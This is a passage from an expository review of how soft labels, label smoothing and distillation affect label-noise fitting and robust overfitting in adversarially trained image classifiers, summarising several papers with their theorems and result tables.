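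A likely reason is that people mislabel unusual images. The CIFAR-10 images that annotators got wrong had higher "memorisation scores", meaning that networks were much worse at classifying these images without having trained on them. Such images have few close neighbours, so a pocket around one of them affects few others.

### When softer labels prevent the exact fit

These theorems require only that the predicted class match the given label, so they also apply to label smoothing. At any α below 1, the given class keeps the largest weight, so a network that fits the smoothed label of the mislabelled cat still predicts dog.

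To prevent the wrong fit, a soft label has to give the true class more weight than the wrong one. Votes from several annotators usually do, since one careless vote can't outweigh the rest. A teacher network can also correct the label. Suppose the training target gives weight λ to the teacher's probabilities p and 1 − λ to the hard label. The true class then overtakes the given class if

λ (p_true − p_given) > 1 − λ

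At λ = 0.8, the mixed label corrects a wrong hard label if the teacher gives the true class a probability more than 0.25 above that of the wrong class. At λ = 0.5, the gap would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so an equal mixture can never correct one. The teacher also can't correct an error it has learned, and it has probably learned the error if it was trained on the same labels until it fitted them all.

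Adversarial training makes a wrong label more difficult to fit, even without softening the label. If a photograph is wrongly labelled "dog", the network must predict "dog" for every input within a small distance of the photograph, not just for the photograph itself. Sanyal and colleagues gave 15 per cent of the MNIST training images random labels. Ordinary training fitted every label. Adversarial training failed to fit the labels of 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels.

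Their conclusion that robust training ignores noisy labels overstates the result. If the experiment used all 60,000 MNIST training images, about 9,000 had random labels, of which about 8,100 were wrong. The adversarially trained network would then still have fitted nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels.

The same resistance affects unusual images with correct labels. Sanyal and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with and without perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1. Training with perturbations lowered accuracy on unperturbed training images from 99.98 to 86.0 per cent, and test accuracy from 95.3 to 81.6 per cent. Some of the test images that the network trained with perturbations got wrong were nearly identical to training images it had failed to fit.

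### Robustness from hard labels

Adversarial training also provides the clearest evidence that networks trained on hard labels can be robust. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one-hot labels, once with ordinary training and once with standard adversarial training. Under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 0 per cent after ordinary training and 46.4 per cent after adversarial training, although accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 94.6 to 84.0 per cent. Label format alone therefore doesn't determine whether a network is robust.

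Larger networks and more data raise the figure. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments (2025), a WideResNet trained on hard labels with additional unlabelled images reached 59.6 per cent. *LTD* (Chen and Lee, 2021) compares methods that use no additional images, taking competitors' results from the public leaderboard RobustBench. Its own method, which uses soft labels, reached 58.2 per cent, and the best competing method reached 58.0 per cent.

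Hard-label adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021), the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack fell from 47.4 per cent at its best checkpoint to 41.4 per cent at the end of training. Over the same period, its accuracy on unperturbed test images rose from 82.7 to 84.9 per cent.

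### The copied label as noise

Dong and colleagues attribute the decline to the labels. Adversarial training perturbs a cat photograph and keeps its label, (1, 0, 0), even though the perturbation may have made the image more ambiguous. They compare this label with the true label distribution, the class probabilities that an ideal classifier would assign to the perturbed image. If the true distribution is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), a label drawn from it would differ from cat one time in ten. They therefore treat keeping the cat label on many such images as equivalent to 10 per cent label noise.

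Their main theorem gives a minimum for this noise. Apart from a small term for sampling error, it is

(ε/2)(1 − q)(σₘ/L) − (ε²/4)σ_M

Here q is the average true probability of the given labels on the unperturbed images, L limits how fast the true probability changes with the input, and σₘ and σ_M limit its curvature. While the perturbation budget ε is small, the minimum noise grows with ε and with the ambiguity of the original images. If every original label were certain, q would be 1 and the bound would not guarantee any noise.

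The theorem assumes that the attack uses the ideal classifier. To extend it to real networks, Dong and colleagues show that an adversarially trained network approximates the true probabilities. Their error bound is small only if a few small balls cover most of the training images. This is doubtful for the same reason that Paleka and Sanyal's covering number is large. The theory therefore makes the mechanism plausible, but the evidence for it comes from experiments.

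In the most direct test, they used an adversarially trained network to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images once, kept the original labels, and then ran ordinary training on these fixed images. With perturbations of 16/255, test error fell and later rose, as in robust overfitting. It did not rise this way with the original images or with images given random noise of up to 80/255. The overfitting therefore depended on perturbations aimed at changing the class, as the label noise account predicts.

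Two other observations support the same conclusion. Robust overfitting nearly disappears when the perturbation budget is small or when the training set contains only images that networks classify confidently. When Dong and colleagues trained a large network for more than 1,000 epochs, its robust test error rose and then fell again. In ordinary training, researchers had seen this second fall mainly when many labels were wrong.

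Even so, a copied label differs from a wrong one, because a perturbed cat usually still looks like a cat. The label (1, 0, 0) gives the right class, but too much probability. A network that fits it doesn't create a small region of the wrong class around the image, as it does around a mislabelled photograph. The theorems about wrong labels therefore don't apply here, and the harm must come from what the network memorises to become so confident.

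### Labels from an adversarially trained teacher

If the copied label is too confident, a better estimate of the true distribution should help. Dong and colleagues took one from a second network with the same architecture, a method known as self-distillation:

1. Train a teacher with ordinary adversarial training and one-hot labels.
2. Divide its logits by a temperature T and mix the resulting probabilities with the one-hot label, giving the probabilities weight λ.
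3. Choose T and λ so that the mixture best predicts the labels of perturbed validation images.
4. Train a new network adversarially, using the mixture as the label for each perturbed image.

On CIFAR-10, the third step chose T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8. Earlier work by Tianlong Chen and colleagues had suggested fixed values of 2 and 0.5. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Data | Labels | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
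|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One-hot | 47.35% | 41.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | Self-distilled, fixed T and λ | 48.76% | 46.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | Self-distilled, chosen T and λ | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | One-hot | 24.79% | 19.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | Self-distilled, fixed T and λ | 25.77% | 23.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | Self-distilled, chosen T and λ | 26.36% | 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | One-hot | 17.20% | 15.40% |
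| Tiny-ImageNet | Self-distilled, fixed T and λ | 17.86% | 17.18% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Self-distilled, chosen T and λ | 18.29% | 18.39% |

The chosen labels add 7.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at the last checkpoint, but only 1.7 at the best checkpoint. Most of the benefit therefore comes from preventing the late decline, which a researcher can also avoid by stopping early. But early stopping gives up some accuracy on unperturbed images that self-distillation keeps. At its best checkpoint, the self-distilled CIFAR-10 network classified 84.3 per cent of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 82.7 per cent for the one-hot network.

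The weight λ may explain part of the difference between fixed and chosen values. With λ = 0.5, the teacher's output can never outweigh the one-hot label, however ambiguous the perturbed image has become, but with λ = 0.8 it can.

### Ambiguous images and low temperatures

One-hot labels are inaccurate for some images even before the images are perturbed. Some MNIST digits could be either of two numbers, many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and ImageNet has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Chen and Lee argue that one-hot labels for such images push the decision boundary to the wrong place. In their simulation, making 3 per cent of the data ambiguous was enough to degrade a classifier trained on one-hot labels.

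Their remedy, low-temperature distillation, takes soft labels from a teacher given only ordinary training. The new network learns these labels on unperturbed images, while a second loss term, taken from TRADES, keeps its outputs on perturbed images close to its outputs on the originals. Unlike defensive distillation, the method raises only the teacher's temperature, which avoids the saturated softmax.

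With a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, the soft labels raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.1 to 55.1 per cent for TRADES and from 56.2 to 56.9 per cent for AWP, which also perturbs the weights. On CIFAR-100, they raised it from 28.9 to 31.1 per cent for AWP. The largest gain was on ImageNet, from 38.1 to 42.1 per cent, which Chen and Lee attribute to the dataset's many ambiguous images. But the ImageNet baseline was another group's network, so differences in training could account for some of the improvement.

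Their test of different temperatures, all with TRADES on CIFAR-10, shows both the benefit of soft labels and its limit:

| Teacher temperature | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 1 | 84.51% | 54.38% |
| 3 | 85.48% | 55.03% |
| 5 | 86.20% | 55.09% |
| 8 | 85.23% | 54.63% |
| 10 | 84.72% | 53.56% |
| 12 | 77.45% | 43.85% |
| 15 | 94.72% | 0.00% |
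| 20 | 94.39% | 0.00% |

A temperature of 1 already gives about two thirds of the best gain. Yet Chen and Lee note that CIFAR-10 networks are usually so confident that their outputs are close to one-hot, so most labels barely change at this temperature. Either the few ambiguous images matter a great deal, or part of the gain comes from something other than the labels. The figure for one-hot labels is a leaderboard result for TRADES, so the two networks may also have differed in training details.

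At temperatures of 15 and above, the labels are close to uniform and the protection disappears. These networks seemed almost 100 per cent robust during training, but AutoAttack fooled them on every image. They also classified more than 94 per cent of unperturbed images correctly, as one would expect without adversarial training. The attack used in training had probably stopped finding effective perturbations, so the networks never learned to resist them. Fu and colleagues found the same gradient masking with heavy label smoothing.

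### Features shared between classes

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) offers a different explanation for both robust overfitting and the benefit of soft labels. Some features belong to more than one class. Wheels, for example, help to distinguish a car from a cat, but they also raise the logit for truck, and a one-hot label for car penalises any probability given to truck. Wei and colleagues suggest that the network uses shared features early in training, when they still reduce the loss, but later stops using them to reduce the loss further. It then loses evidence that would have helped it classify new images. If a soft label gives truck some probability, the network does not need to drop the shared features.

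To measure the use of shared features, they recorded how much each feature in the network's last hidden layer contributes to the logit of the correct class, averaged over perturbed test images from that class. They then compared these profiles between classes and added up the positive similarities, which can total at most 90 for ten classes. For a ResNet-18 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the sum was 16.7 after ten epochs, 25.6 at the best checkpoint and 9.0 at the end. Robust accuracy also rose and then fell, from 36.9 to 47.8 and then 42.5 per cent. With distilled labels, neither measure changed much between the best and last checkpoints.

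The pattern also held for CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet, Euclidean perturbations and a vision transformer. At 16/255, the network learned fewer shared features, with a peak of 17.5, and robust accuracy later fell by 3.2 points instead of 5.3. But these are only correlations. Wei and colleagues did not make a network keep its shared features while holding everything else fixed, so the loss of these features could be a symptom of memorisation.

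They also analysed a linear model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, with weight w₁, and shares one feature with each of the other two classes, with weight w₂. Every feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ. A shared feature raises two logits equally, so it helps only against the third class. The gap to the closest rival is therefore

w₁E + w₂ min(C, C′) − 2ε(w₁ + w₂)

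where E is the class's own feature, C and C′ are the shared ones, and the last term is the effect of the attack. The smaller of C and C′ has an average of μ − σ/√π. Giving weight to the shared features therefore raises the average gap only if ε is below (μ − σ/√π)/2, whereas the class's own feature remains worthwhile up to μ/2. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the limits are 0.36 and 0.5. Between them, training sets w₂ to zero, although a positive w₂ would make correct predictions under attack more likely.

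This part of the theory shows how minimising a robust loss can make a classifier discard useful evidence. The theorem on soft labels is less convincing because it largely assumes the benefit it is meant to explain. Wei and colleagues model label smoothing with a loss that falls directly as the logits for the wrong classes rise, and in their model only shared features can raise those logits. Adding the same number to every logit would also lower this loss, but would leave the actual smoothed cross-entropy unchanged.

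### Smoothing by difficulty

A third explanation focuses on difficult training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network misclassified them during training. A network adversarially trained without the 5,000 most difficult images misclassified all of them under attack, while one trained with them included could reach 100 per cent accuracy on them. The second network had evidently memorised these images, because nothing the first learned from the other 45,000 worked on them.

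Leaving out the 10,000 most difficult training images raised robust accuracy on test images from 51.8 to 53.4 per cent but lowered accuracy on unperturbed ones from 87.2 to 84.7 per cent. Lee and colleagues therefore kept the images and softened their labels. The easiest image kept its one-hot label, the most difficult one got the most smoothing, and the rest fell in between. For comparison, they also smoothed all labels equally, using the same average amount of smoothing.

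The table shows the results of adversarial training with a WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255. A³ is an attack that adapts its starting points to the network and is stronger than PGD:

| Data | Attack | One-hot labels | Uniform smoothing | Smoothing by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 56.44% | 57.20% | 58.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | A³ | 51.80% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 31.82% | 32.26% | 35.10% |
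| CIFAR-100 | A³ | 27.36% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
| SVHN | PGD | 52.88% | 66.20% | 76.53% |
| SVHN | A³ | 35.20% | 38.44% | 42.01% |
| STL-10 | PGD | 36.49% | 35.66% | 38.27% |
| STL-10 | A³ | 33.12% | 32.05% | 34.75% |

Under A³, smoothing by difficulty adds about two points on three of the data sets and nearly seven on SVHN. Under PGD, the gain on SVHN appears more than three times as large, at 23.7 points. Soft labels can therefore inflate scores even when they are combined with adversarial training and the smoothing is moderate on average.

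Uniform smoothing adds only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 under A³ and lowers accuracy on STL-10, so softness alone doesn't explain the benefit. Class similarity doesn't seem essential either. Lee and colleagues' method spreads the removed weight evenly over the wrong classes, yet in their comparison on CIFAR-10 it reached 54.0 per cent under A³, slightly more than the 53.5 per cent for a combination of distillation and weight averaging. This counts against shared features as the main reason soft labels help, and fits better with the idea that they stop the network from memorising images whose labels it can't learn any other way.

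Lee and colleagues replaced the labels of the 5,000 most difficult images with random ones and trained adversarially. Robust accuracy hardly changed, whereas random labels on the 5,000 easiest images steadily lowered it. This would explain Paleka and Sanyal's finding that human labeling mistakes do little harm, if people mostly mislabel images that networks also find difficult.

### Smoothing by class

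Zhao and colleagues give sharper labels to difficult classes, which appears to be the opposite adjustment. They aim to protect the weakest classes, because a good average can hide poor accuracy on them. The standard adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 46.4 per cent robust accuracy overall, but only 16.8 per cent on its worst class.

One network was trained with a smoothing weight of 0.2 for every class, and another with 0.05 for difficult classes and 0.35 for easy ones. Under PGD, the second network raised accuracy on the two weakest classes from 24.2 to 30.2 per cent and from 30.9 to 39.1 per cent, while average robust accuracy rose only from 52.1 to 52.4 per cent. Fitting a sharper label requires a larger logit gap, so training concentrates more on the difficult classes, which have the sharper labels.

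The full method takes soft labels from a larger, adversarially trained teacher and lowers the teacher's temperature for any class on which the new network's loss is above average. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.0 per cent on the worst class and 50.3 per cent on average. That average is 3.8 points above adversarial training with one-hot labels, but the larger teacher probably contributed much of the gain. RSLAD, an earlier method that also learns from a robust teacher but doesn't adjust the labels by class, reached 25.5 per cent on the worst class and 51.3 per cent on average. The adjustment therefore lowers average accuracy by about one point and raises worst-class accuracy by 5.5 points.

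The two approaches are compatible because a difficult image is not the same as a difficult class. An odd photograph of a ship may resemble nothing in the test set, so a network gains little by memorising it. Cats are a difficult class, but a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images are cats, and what the network learns from a typical cat photograph helps it classify many of them.
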